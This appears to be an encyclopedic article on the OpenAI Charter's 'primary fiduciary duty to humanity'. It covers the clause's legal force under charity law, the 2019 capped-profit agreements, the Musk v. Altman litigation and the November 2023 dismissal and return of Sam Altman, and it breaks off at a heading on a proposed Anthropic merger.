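# The OpenAI Charter's "primary fiduciary duty to humanity"

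## The Charter clause and the agreements that put it above investors

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company behind ChatGPT, published a short statement of principles called the OpenAI Charter in April 2018, when it was a research charity with no shareholders. The Charter states, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." This was an odd sentence for a laboratory to publish, because company directors normally owe a fiduciary duty to the company and its shareholders, and courts enforce it. A year later, OpenAI took on investors and wrote versions of the promise into the contracts they signed.

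### A charity without shareholders

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation, OpenAI, Inc., as Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service, confirms. A corporation begins when someone files a certificate of incorporation with the state. This short public document sets the corporation's name, purpose and basic powers, and overrides anything the managers write elsewhere. OpenAI's certificate, filed on 8 December 2015, is included in the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that the nonprofit filed with California's registry of charities. The certificate gave the corporation no capital stock, so nobody could own a share of it, and barred it from operating for anyone's private gain. If the corporation dissolved, whatever remained after paying its debts would go to another charity or to a government for public use.

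A charity has no owners, so its directors must follow its charitable purpose, the public benefit for which it holds its money. OpenAI's fairly modest purpose in 2015 was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public, and to release that technology openly "when applicable". The purpose clause contained no reference to humanity or artificial general intelligence (AGI). The federal tax authority recognized OpenAI as a public charity in November 2016.

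Under OpenAI's bylaws of January 2016, the directors in office were the only voting members, so they elected their own successors, could remove one another, and voted on any change to the bylaws or the certificate of incorporation.

A fiduciary is a person legally entrusted with someone else's interests, such as a trustee who looks after a child's inheritance. Lawyers usually divide the fiduciary's duty into loyalty and care. Loyalty forbids fiduciaries to use their position for their own gain, and care requires them to inform themselves and decide with reasonable diligence. Both duties must be owed to someone or serve a purpose. A trustee owes loyalty to a named beneficiary, a company director to the company and its shareholders, and a charity's director to its charitable purpose.

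### What the Charter promises

OpenAI presented the Charter as a strategy refined over two years with advice from inside and outside the organization. The Charter opens with OpenAI's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It said it would try to build such systems itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve the same outcome.

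Four headings follow. Under "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. "Long-term safety" covers safety research and the stop-and-assist clause, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it. The clause would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Under "Technical leadership", OpenAI argued that it had to work at the cutting edge of AI because advocacy alone would not be enough. "Cooperative orientation" covers work with other institutions. There, OpenAI also warned that it expected to publish less of its research as safety and security concerns grew. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased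 OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the text unchanged since at least March 2019.

The fiduciary sentence appears under the Charter's first heading. In the next sentence, OpenAI says it expects to need "substantial resources" and promises to work at all times to "minimize conflicts of interest" among its staff and stakeholders that could compromise benefits for everyone. The drafters therefore already saw that the need for money could create such conflicts, but they promised only to minimize them, not to avoid them. The Charter doesn't mention investors, since OpenAI was then a charity without stock and had none, though "stakeholders" is broad enough to include them. Calling the duty to humanity "primary" also implies that there are lesser duties, which the Charter doesn't list.

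The hardest word to interpret is "our", which the Charter does not define. In April 2018 it most naturally referred to the nonprofit, where the directors are the people who most clearly carry fiduciary duties. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, read it much that way in testimony to Congress in May 2023. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter from former OpenAI employees, law professors and nonprofit groups, quotes his testimony that each director had to act in furtherance of the mission and that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". The Charter's wording stayed the same, but the meaning of "our" changed in March 2019, when OpenAI announced that its name would from then on refer to a new for-profit partnership, which employed most of the staff.

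Nobody signed the Charter, and it has no amendment procedure and no penalty for breach. On its own it was a public promise, so any legal force the duty had must have come from charity law and the 2019 contracts.

### How the 2019 company ranked the mission above profit

OpenAI wanted investors because computing power was expensive. It had raised $130.5 million in donations as a nonprofit, according to Not For Private Gain. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general defending its plans, OpenAI said that by 2018 its board saw the rising cost of computing as a threat to the mission. It added that GPT-3, its 2020 language model, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released in 2018.

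On 11 March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership that it called a "capped-profit" company. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, while limited partners contribute money or work and share the profits without managing anything. The general partner ordinarily owes its fiduciary duties to the partnership and the limited partners. The nonprofit's directors had to be loyal to a charitable purpose, but by default the business they now controlled would have had to be run in the interests of its investors. Delaware law lets the partners avoid this conflict by rewriting those duties by contract.

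OpenAI announced that the partnership's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the aims of the Charter. The wording clearly echoes the 2018 sentence, but the Charter's duty is owed to humanity, whereas the partnership's obligation was to carry out the aims of a document. That obligation is much easier to put in a contract, and it leaves open whether anyone can owe a fiduciary duty to humanity, or who could enforce one.

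The nonprofit's board also controlled the partnership, through the general partner, and investors had no say in management. When the partnership later became a limited liability company (LLC), the nonprofit kept control through a wholly owned manager, OpenAI GP LLC. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2020), the nonprofit told the tax authority that it had required the partnership agreement to put exempt purposes ahead of maximizing the other participants' profits. It listed this requirement and its control of the general partner among the steps it had taken to safeguard its tax exemption. A charity can lose that exemption if it hands its assets to a business run for private investors, so OpenAI needed a ranking of this kind whatever its founders believed.

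Investors and employees signed paperwork that put the obligation to the Charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". This rule appeared in a large purple box on the first page. The operating agreement, which governed the company after it became an LLC, contained the same rule. Not For Private Gain (2025), in a follow-up letter that May, quotes the agreement as saying that the company's duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles takes "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The company might never make a profit, had no obligation to try, and could put all its cash back into research. The agreement also advised investors to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation".

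If the board had held back a lucrative model for a year of safety testing, an investor's complaint about the lost money would have failed, because investors had agreed beforehand that the mission outranked their returns. If the board had instead rushed the model out to please investors, they would have had no reason to object, and the public would have had no contract to sue on. The precedence clause was therefore much better at protecting a board that wanted to put the mission first than at compelling one that did not. Not For Private Gain argues that the contract did not have to compel the board on its own, because the nonprofit had full management control of the company and the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervised the nonprofit. An attorney general could therefore influence the company through the nonprofit's board. This argument depends on the nonprofit's control being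 complete, and the letter concedes that the operating agreement, which lists the nonprofit's powers, was not public.

The cap on returns instead governed how the money would be divided if OpenAI succeeded. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and everything above that belonged to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could collect up to $1 billion; if the stake would otherwise have earned $1.5 billion, the remaining $500 million went to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated each cap in advance and expected later ones to be lower. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019), published in *Fortune* that July after Microsoft invested $1 billion, reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round and that OpenAI would not disclose its cap. A hundredfold cap would take effect only if OpenAI became one of the most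 profitable investments ever made, which OpenAI said would happen if it built AGI. Below that level of return, only the precedence clause and the board protected the mission from investors' interests.

This arrangement relied heavily on the directors, and OpenAI also limited their financial interests. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners and the mission might conflict, including payouts to investors and employees. Three of the eight directors in March 2019 worked for the company: Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. A fourth, Reid Hoffman, had a charitable foundation among the first investors, so such conflicts were plausible. The voting rule is the closest the structure comes to the Charter's promise about conflicts of interest,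 but it is narrower, because a director whose salary or reputation depended on OpenAI could still vote if they held no stake.

OpenAI reserved the right to "update our implementation as the world changes", but said it was committed to the mission "legally and personally". In April 2020, two years after publishing the Charter, the nonprofit added the mission to its certificate of incorporation. The amended charitable purpose used the Charter's phrase, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a public benefit corporation replaced the capped-profit company in October 2025.

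### Staff: what was contract and what was culture

Employees who held a stake in the company were limited partners like the investors and signed the same subordination terms. A later example is OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract for a company through which staff held units, or shares of future profit. A notice headed "IMPORTANT" on its first page repeats the precedence rule almost word for word. A quarter of an employee's units vested after one year and the rest month by month over the next three. Employees accepted that OpenAI might spend the profits on research and never pay them out.

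The duty in that notice belongs to the company. An employee who signed the agreement accepted coming second to the mission, but did not take on a personal duty to humanity. The agreement also required people who left to sign a general release of claims against Aestas and its other members within 60 days or lose all their units. Subordinating employees' pay to the mission did not in itself give them a way to hold OpenAI to it.

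In early 2020, *MIT Technology Review* published the journalist Karen Hao's account of three days at OpenAI's office. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), Hao reported that OpenAI tied employees' pay to how well they adhered to the Charter, and that Brockman recited it "like scripture". She also found a gap between what the company professed in public and how it worked in private.

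A pay criterion has some force because it affects what employees earn. But managers write the criteria and decide who has met them, and they can drop the Charter from the list without asking an investor, a court or the public. The criterion also tests whether employees follow the Charter as their managers read it, so it is of little use when the managers themselves depart from it. The reverence Hao described is a matter of culture, but it could still affect what the company does. OpenAI's 2025 letter to California's attorney general quotes former employees who called the nonprofit structure "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent", and a company has some reason to keep a promise it uses to recruit people.

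The operating agreement gave precedence to the Charter's principles, and OpenAI could rewrite the Charter at any time. None of these papers settled whether a new version would have changed what investors had agreed to, or whether the text they knew at signing would still have applied. The question never came up because OpenAI never changed the Charter.

| Document | Whom it bound | Who could change it |
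|---|---|---|
| Charter (2018) | Nobody by contract, except through agreements that referred to it | OpenAI, with no set procedure |
| Certificate of incorporation (2015, amended 2020) | The nonprofit and its directors | The directors, by voting for an amendment and filing it with Delaware |
| Operating agreement | The capped-profit company, its investors, and employees with a stake | The parties, on terms that OpenAI did not publish |
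| Staff paperwork | Employees who signed it to receive a stake | OpenAI for new recruits; for existing holders, the amendment terms of each agreement applied |

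## Whether anyone can owe a fiduciary duty to humanity, and who could enforce it

The obvious objection to the Charter's sentence is that no court could apply it. A fiduciary owes loyalty to someone in particular, who can sue if the fiduciary betrays them. Humanity cannot hire a lawyer, consent to a risk or forgive a breach, and its members want incompatible things. On this view, the sentence is rhetoric because nobody can complain of a breach or say what would count as one.

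Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, compares the clause with *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a famous New York case about two business partners who leased a building together. When the lease was about to end, the landlord offered Salmon a better deal, and he took it without telling Meinhard. The court held that Salmon had breached his duty to Meinhard. The case involved one partner, one opportunity and one failure to disclose it, and Latsonas finds it hard to see how a duty as broad as OpenAI's could bind anyone in the same way.

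The objection is that nobody could sue to enforce the duty and that the duty is too vague to break. Charity law provides a good answer to the first complaint but only a partial answer to the second.

### A purpose in place of a person

Charities have always had this problem, since a fund for the poor or for medical research has no single beneficiary who can sue. Justice Walsh (1991) addressed it for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Oberly v. Kirby*. The case concerned a family foundation whose certificate committed it to "religious, charitable, scientific, literary and educational purposes", which is wider than OpenAI's purpose and names no beneficiary. The court nonetheless held that the people in control had "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets", and that any action that posed "a palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals would exceed the corporation's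 powers. The beneficiaries take the place of a business's stockholders, and the attorney general represents them.

The objection's first premise is therefore wrong about charities, where a public official does the complaining.

The same case shows how lenient courts can be with a charity's directors. Fred Kirby was the foundation's only member for eleven years, although its certificate required three. He then secretly appointed his wife and four children as members, and together they removed his siblings from the board. The court agreed that he had violated the certificate but left him in office, because nobody had proved that the foundation lost money or that he had gained any. The attorney general also challenged a deal in which the foundation swapped its shares in Alleghany, a company Kirby chaired, for American Express stock. All four of the foundation's directors owned Alleghany shares.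 The judges ruled that the directors had to prove the deal was fair, and found it fair because the foundation had received more than it could have got elsewhere. As they would with business directors, they also declined to second-guess the wisdom of charity directors' valid decisions.

Critics of OpenAI have relied on the stricter half of this opinion. The coalition Not For Private Gain argued that taking control of the company away from the nonprofit would be such a palpable threat to the nonprofit's purpose. *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*, by the nonprofit-law scholar Rose Chan Loui and her co-authors, argued that a charity may abandon its purpose only in extraordinary circumstances, and that OpenAI's were not. Both arguments concern removing the nonprofit's control, where a threat to the purpose is easiest to identify. An ordinary product decision would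 be much harder to challenge.

### Three readings of the clause

On one reading, the Charter's sentence describes the legal duty of the nonprofit's directors. Charity law supports this reading, though the duty comes from the certificate of incorporation and the Charter adds little to it. In the Kirby case, a close parallel, the son of a foundation's founder wrote a letter in 1966 hoping that later generations of the family would take an interest in managing the foundation. The court gave the letter no legal force because nobody had put the wish into the certificate or the bylaws, but it added that such a letter might help to interpret an ambiguous certificate. Similarly, a court could enforce the mission that OpenAI wrote into its certificate in 2020, and might consult the Charter to decide what benefiting all of humanity involves. On this reading, "duty to humanity" is loose shorthand for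 a duty to a purpose that serves humanity, and it gives no individual a right to sue.

The sentence can also be read as setting a priority within the company, which the operating agreement turned into contract terms. That priority supported the board against investors, but only while the contracts lasted.

Finally, it can be a moral commitment of the staff. Latsonas compares this to a friend's veganism. If the friend orders a steak after years of lecturing everyone, they may think less of him, but he has broken no law. A moral commitment can still require more than the law does, so a researcher might reasonably resign over a release even if the directors had breached no legal duty and a court would leave the decision to them.

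### A hard case: releasing a model early

Suppose OpenAI has a model that is unusually good at designing drugs. Releasing it this spring would help patients who will otherwise die before next year. The safety staff want another year of testing because they think the model could also help someone build a pathogen. Both the patients and everyone exposed to the later risk are part of humanity.

The duty of loyalty bars directors from releasing the model to raise the value of their own shares or to do an investor a favor. They may consider the revenue only as a means to the mission, although OpenAI's need for capital makes this a large exception. A director who owned shares in the company would be in roughly the same position as the Kirby directors. If no independent group of directors approved the release, a court might well require those who voted for it to prove that it was fair to the charity.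 A director who traded on advance knowledge of the release date would be disloyal even if the charity lost nothing.

The duty of loyalty does not determine how the directors should weigh the patients against everyone else. Suppose early release would save 10,000 patients but add a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills 10 million people. The expected number of deaths is then the same whether the directors release early or wait. The choice depends on how far they trust the one-in-a-thousand estimate, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and on whether they think a small chance of a huge loss is worse than a certain smaller one. The Charter mentions both broad benefits and long-term safety, but it gives no rule for weighing one against the other.

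A Delaware court would probably defer to either decision, provided that the directors had no personal interest in it and had informed themselves, which would include studying the test results. They might not need an outside evaluation, since the Kirby directors did not need an investment bank's opinion on their share swap. The court would stop deferring if the safety staff had warned that release would probably cause mass deaths and the board had gone ahead anyway. That would threaten the purpose itself, and an attorney general would have a case.

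### Attorneys general

In *Oberly*, Delaware's attorney general complained that it was unfair to make beneficiaries rely on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court replied that Delaware law gives the job to that official regardless. It added that an attorney general who fails to challenge a transaction in effect ratifies it on the beneficiaries' behalf.

The attorney general's office does intervene in small matters. *In the Matter of The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, Inc* (Wright, 2026), a Delaware magistrate's report, describes a widow who asked the court to backdate her election as a foundation's sole director so that about $80,000 in donations would count as valid. The attorney general objected to the date, and the magistrate recommended denying the request. Checking a date is far easier than judging whether an AI laboratory has tested a model enough. Still, the attorneys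 general of Delaware and California got OpenAI to accept conditions before its 2025 restructuring. In WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, Jennings described an "ongoing duty to hold OpenAI accountable".

### Donors: *Musk v. Altman*

Whether a donor can sue depends partly on the state. Wright quotes an older Delaware decision under which donors who have given up all interest in a charitable fund have no standing to sue over how the charity uses it. California's rules are more permissive. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated about $38 million to it between 2016 and 2020, sued in federal court in Oakland, California, on 5 August 2024.

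Musk's central claim was that Altman and Brockman had taken his money on the promise that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, then built a business with it. He alleged breach of a charitable trust, which arises when someone hands over property that the recipient must use for a stated charitable purpose. He also alleged breach of contract, fraud, false advertising, racketeering and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of helping.

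In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she called the existence of a charitable trust "a toss-up", but offered an early trial because of the public interest at stake.

Two months later, Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*, dismissed the express contract claim because several years of emails did not amount to an express contract. She also dismissed the false advertising claim, since Musk had helped to write the public statements he complained about. In the claim closest to the Charter's sentence, Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, accused Altman and Brockman of breaching their fiduciary duties to the nonprofit. The judge dismissed that claim too, holding that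 Musk and Zilis had no standing to sue on the nonprofit's behalf. The charitable trust, fraud and unjust enrichment claims survived, which left a case about promises to a donor.

In October 2025, OpenAI asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial (OpenAI, 2025). It argued that a donor has no special interest in a charity's affairs, and that Musk had given up any interest by donating through intermediaries. These included donor-advised funds, which take ownership of a donor's money before passing it on. OpenAI also argued that he had never specified a purpose for his gifts.

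Gonzalez Rogers rejected the motion in January 2026. Her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* relies on a 1964 California ruling that lets people with a "sufficient special interest" in a charitable trust enforce it alongside the attorney general. She also cited a 2005 case in which a donor paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA. The university failed to appoint a qualified surgeon, and the court let the donor sue.

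The order also sets out the evidence, much of it embarrassing to both sides. In November 2017, soon after he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, Brockman wrote privately that if they became a for-profit within three months "then it was a lie". In March 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. But Musk had proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, "as its cash cow". Altman sent him draft terms for the new company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk replied to neither. But the judge saw no evidence that Altman had told him two important details: that the company's profits had to pass a cap of more than $250 billion before the nonprofit received the excess, and that the nonprofit had transferred "substantially all" of its intellectual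 property to the company.

By the time of the trial, Musk had narrowed his case against OpenAI to breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Fortune, 2026). The jury was advisory, so the judge would decide the case. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Musk's lawyer compared OpenAI during the three-week trial to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control and stopped paying when they refused. They said he sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had started a competitor, xAI.

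OpenAI also argued that Musk had sued too late. A claim for breach of charitable trust has a three-year limit, so any harm before 5 August 2021 was too old to sue over. OpenAI pointed out that it had announced the capped-profit company in 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the profit caps.

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that the claims were too late, so they answered only the first question on the verdict form. Gonzalez Rogers was already hearing evidence on remedies, from an expert who traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, when the jury finished. She adopted the finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that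 she saw substantial evidence for the jury's conclusion and suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder (2026).

The verdict established only that Musk sued too late. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether a charitable trust existed or whether OpenAI had breached it, though OpenAI's lead lawyer called the verdict substantive and said it confirmed that OpenAI was a mission-driven nonprofit. A victory for Musk would not have settled the meaning of the Charter either, since he had given most of his money before OpenAI published it. The January ruling on donors' standing is useful to future plaintiffs, but it comes from a single trial judge, so other courts need not follow it.

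### Employees

Employees are the people most likely to know when a board has neglected its purpose. Their job alone would probably not give them standing to sue over it, so their main power is to tell someone who can. In May 2024 it became public that departing OpenAI staff had to sign agreements not to criticize the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that Altman at first denied knowing about the agreements, and that documents with his signature later surfaced. An attorney general investigating how the board treated safety would have had to start with former employees who risked losing much of their savings by talking.

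In April 2025, twelve former employees who had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024 asked to file an amicus brief, a submission from outsiders to a case, supporting Musk's claims. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig submitted the request for them. They told the court that the Charter had been central to their decision to join, and that OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control to recruit people who worried about safety. Some recruits had turned down offers from Google or Anthropic. The group also argued that if shareholders took control, OpenAI could no longer credibly promise to stop and assist a rival, because shareholders would want it to race ahead.

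Todor Markov, one of the twelve, went further in a declaration quoted by Goldman (2025) in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*. He said the Charter had served as "a smoke screen" to attract idealistic staff while providing "no real check" on growth. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but much of his savings was in OpenAI equity and he expected to lose money if Musk won. OpenAI did not respond directly to his allegations about Altman, but said that the nonprofit would remain and the mission would stay the same.

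The twelve people volunteered for a lawsuit, so they are not a fair sample of the staff, but they can speak reliably about why they took the job. Their account suggests that the promise helped OpenAI to hire. Markov's view that OpenAI's leaders never meant the promise has weaker support, because he inferred it largely from how Altman handled the exit agreements. Gonzalez Rogers declined to accept the brief, saying that it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions then before her.

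### Members of the public

The Charter's primary duty is to humanity, but members of the general public generally can't go to court to enforce it. The 1964 California ruling that let trustees and others with a special interest sue was meant to exclude the general public, for fear of harassing lawsuits against charities. People can still write to the attorney general. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, urged California's attorney general to investigate whether OpenAI's for-profit arm had taken effective control of the nonprofit and, if appropriate, to seek the nonprofit's dissolution and move its assets to other charitable work. A petition published by the San Francisco Foundation, a local grantmaking charity, also asked him to investigate. California's attorney general can authorize a private party, called a relator, to sue over a charity's conduct, but without that permission the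 petitioners could only wait for his answer.

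## How the duty was invoked and contested in November 2023

A charity's directors can act on its purpose without asking a court, while outsiders struggle to enforce it. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive. By the following Tuesday they had agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four were leaving the board. Both the directors and the staff who demanded their resignations said they were serving the mission.

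### The dismissal and the return

The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, according to a law journal article on the episode by Fan and Nguyen. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. In an October 2025 deposition (sworn testimony before trial) in Elon Musk's lawsuit, he said removal had not been feasible until several directors left and Altman's friends no longer had an obvious majority.

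D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner held no shares in the company. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reports from court evidence that Sutskever's vested shares were worth about $4 billion. He therefore had a great deal to lose if the dismissal went badly. OpenAI's 2019 rules barred directors with a stake from some votes. Excluding Sutskever and Brockman would not have changed the result, because three of the remaining four directors wanted to remove Altman.

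In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said the board had found that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered the board's work. The directors gave no examples. They restated the mission and said their fundamental responsibility was to "advance OpenAI's mission and preserve the principles of its Charter". They did not quote the Charter's sentence about a fiduciary duty to humanity, though they plainly relied on the same idea.

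The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, then replaced her within two days with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless every director resigned and the two men returned. By that evening, 747 of about 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed.

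The signatories also appealed to the mission. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes their claim that the directors' resignation "would best serve our mission, company, stakeholders, employees and the public". Some of them also had money at stake, because OpenAI was preparing a tender offer in which employees could sell their shares to investors. A collapse would have put that sale at risk.

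On 21 November the board decided to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined the board. Taylor (2023) said the new board would focus on stabilizing the company, finding more directors and improving governance.

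### The board's argument

Toner gave the fullest public version of the board's case in a podcast interview, The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She argued that the nonprofit's directors had to put the mission ahead of profits and investors, and that to do so they needed to know what the company was doing. Altman was their main source of information, she said, and once they stopped believing him they could no longer oversee the company, so replacing him served the mission.

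Toner said, for example, that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, an investment fund connected to the company. She also said he repeatedly gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. After she co-wrote a paper that was more favorable to Anthropic than to OpenAI, she said, he lied to other directors to get her off the board.

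McCauley's deposition supports much of this. Heath quotes her agreeing that six matters contributed to the dismissal. Three concerned safety reviews. Altman had told the board that a safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. He had not disclosed a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without review. He had also claimed, wrongly in her view, that the legal department had said no review of GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, was needed. The other three matters were the ChatGPT launch, his slowness in adding an AI safety expert to the board, and a false report that McCauley wanted Toner to leave. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports McCauley's summary: "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

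David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified at the trial that a nonprofit's board may properly fire a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. He added that a board could not accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and misleading others about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour and asked him to assume their version of the facts. His opinion therefore supports the principle but is not evidence of what Altman did.

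The evidence against Altman was uneven. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever had compiled a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most of its screenshots came from Murati. Under questioning, Sutskever conceded that he had not checked several of her accounts with the people involved, and that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He said he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge.

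This weakens the GPT-4 Turbo allegation more than it weakens the board's overall case. Toner and McCauley knew firsthand what Altman had failed to tell them. Murati herself testified that Altman had undermined her and set executives against one another (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). The directors could have good reason to doubt what Altman told them without proving every incident.

How the directors acted on that doubt is harder to defend. They gave Altman no chance to answer and did not warn the staff or Microsoft. Toner replied that Altman would have done everything in his power to undermine the board if he had suspected anything. Sutskever likewise feared that Altman would make the discussions "disappear". These are reasonable grounds for secrecy before the vote, since directors who distrust a chief executive can hardly rely on him to cooperate with an inquiry into himself.

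After the vote, the board had much less reason for secrecy. Murati wanted Altman back and said the board had not followed a trustworthy process or been transparent. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candor, according to Wired's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Altman told the jury that the board had offered him little justification, Quartz (2026) reports.

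Toner has said employees feared retaliation from Altman, and Sutskever sent his memo by disappearing email because he worried about leaks. A full explanation might have exposed the board's informants. But the directors could have mentioned the ChatGPT launch and the Startup Fund without exposing anyone, because they knew about both firsthand. The podcast's host said Toner later kept quiet on advice during an investigation, but that does not explain the board's silence during the first weekend.

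### Trust, safety and the WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings but not the full report. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances.

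Toner agreed that safety was not the reason for the dismissal, but still thought it consistent with the board's duty to humanity. OpenAI's directors could object to unreliable information about safety reviews without thinking GPT-4 Turbo dangerous, just as an airline's directors might dismiss a chief executive for misreporting inspections without believing that any particular aircraft was about to crash. WilmerHale's finding rules out the popular story that the board had discovered some alarming new technology, but it does not refute the argument about oversight.

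WilmerHale also concluded that the board's statement had accurately described its reasons. It found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These two findings are compatible because a board may dismiss a chief executive it could also lawfully keep. OODA Loop (2024) quotes Taylor as saying that the directors had acted in good faith. The directors' case depends most on whether Altman had misled them, which OpenAI's summary does not settle.

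The summary also came from the board that had just decided to keep Altman. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial, since Altman had proposed him as a director and she recalled Taylor mentioning their many connections. Shivon Zilis, a former director who had joined Musk's lawsuit, complained that WilmerHale had not told the public what really happened. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

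### "Consistent with the mission"

The staff letter accused the board of telling OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Associated Press (2023) reported the accusation from a copy of the letter, which did not name the speaker. The speaker was Toner, who confirmed and explained the remark that December in an interview with The Wall Street Journal, *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*.

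During tense negotiations between the directors and the executives after the dismissal, a lawyer for OpenAI warned that the board's decision could lead to the company's collapse. Toner answered, "That would actually be consistent with the mission." Sutskever remembered the exchange slightly differently. He recalled the executives saying that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. In his account, Toner contradicted them, and he thought she had put it even more directly than the letter did.

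That weekend, OpenAI's lawyer also told the directors that staying on would be illegal, because they would breach their fiduciary duties if the company fell apart. Toner considered this an "intimidation tactic" and replied that the nonprofit's mission came first. She later said she had meant only that OpenAI's survival was not, by definition, necessary for AGI to benefit humanity, and that the directors had all worked hard to keep the company going.

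This is right as a general claim. The Charter allows for others to achieve the mission, and a charity's directors cannot treat the survival of a subsidiary as their purpose. But the lawyer also had a point, because directors must protect a charity's assets, as the court held in the Kirby case, and the company was by far the nonprofit's most valuable asset. Directors who carelessly let it collapse could have faced a serious complaint, but the collapse alone would not have proved a breach.

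The remark is much weaker as a judgment about that weekend. If OpenAI had collapsed, most of its researchers would probably have gone to Microsoft and continued much the same work. Microsoft's directors answered to shareholders, and no nonprofit board could have stopped them. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes, Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, apart from AGI. Destroying OpenAI would therefore have removed the nonprofit's control without doing much to stop the technology. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which letting the company die would serve the mission, but at that moment his answer was "definitely" no. The staff had the stronger argument, although their own threat to leave made the collapse likely.

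### The proposal to merge with Anthropic

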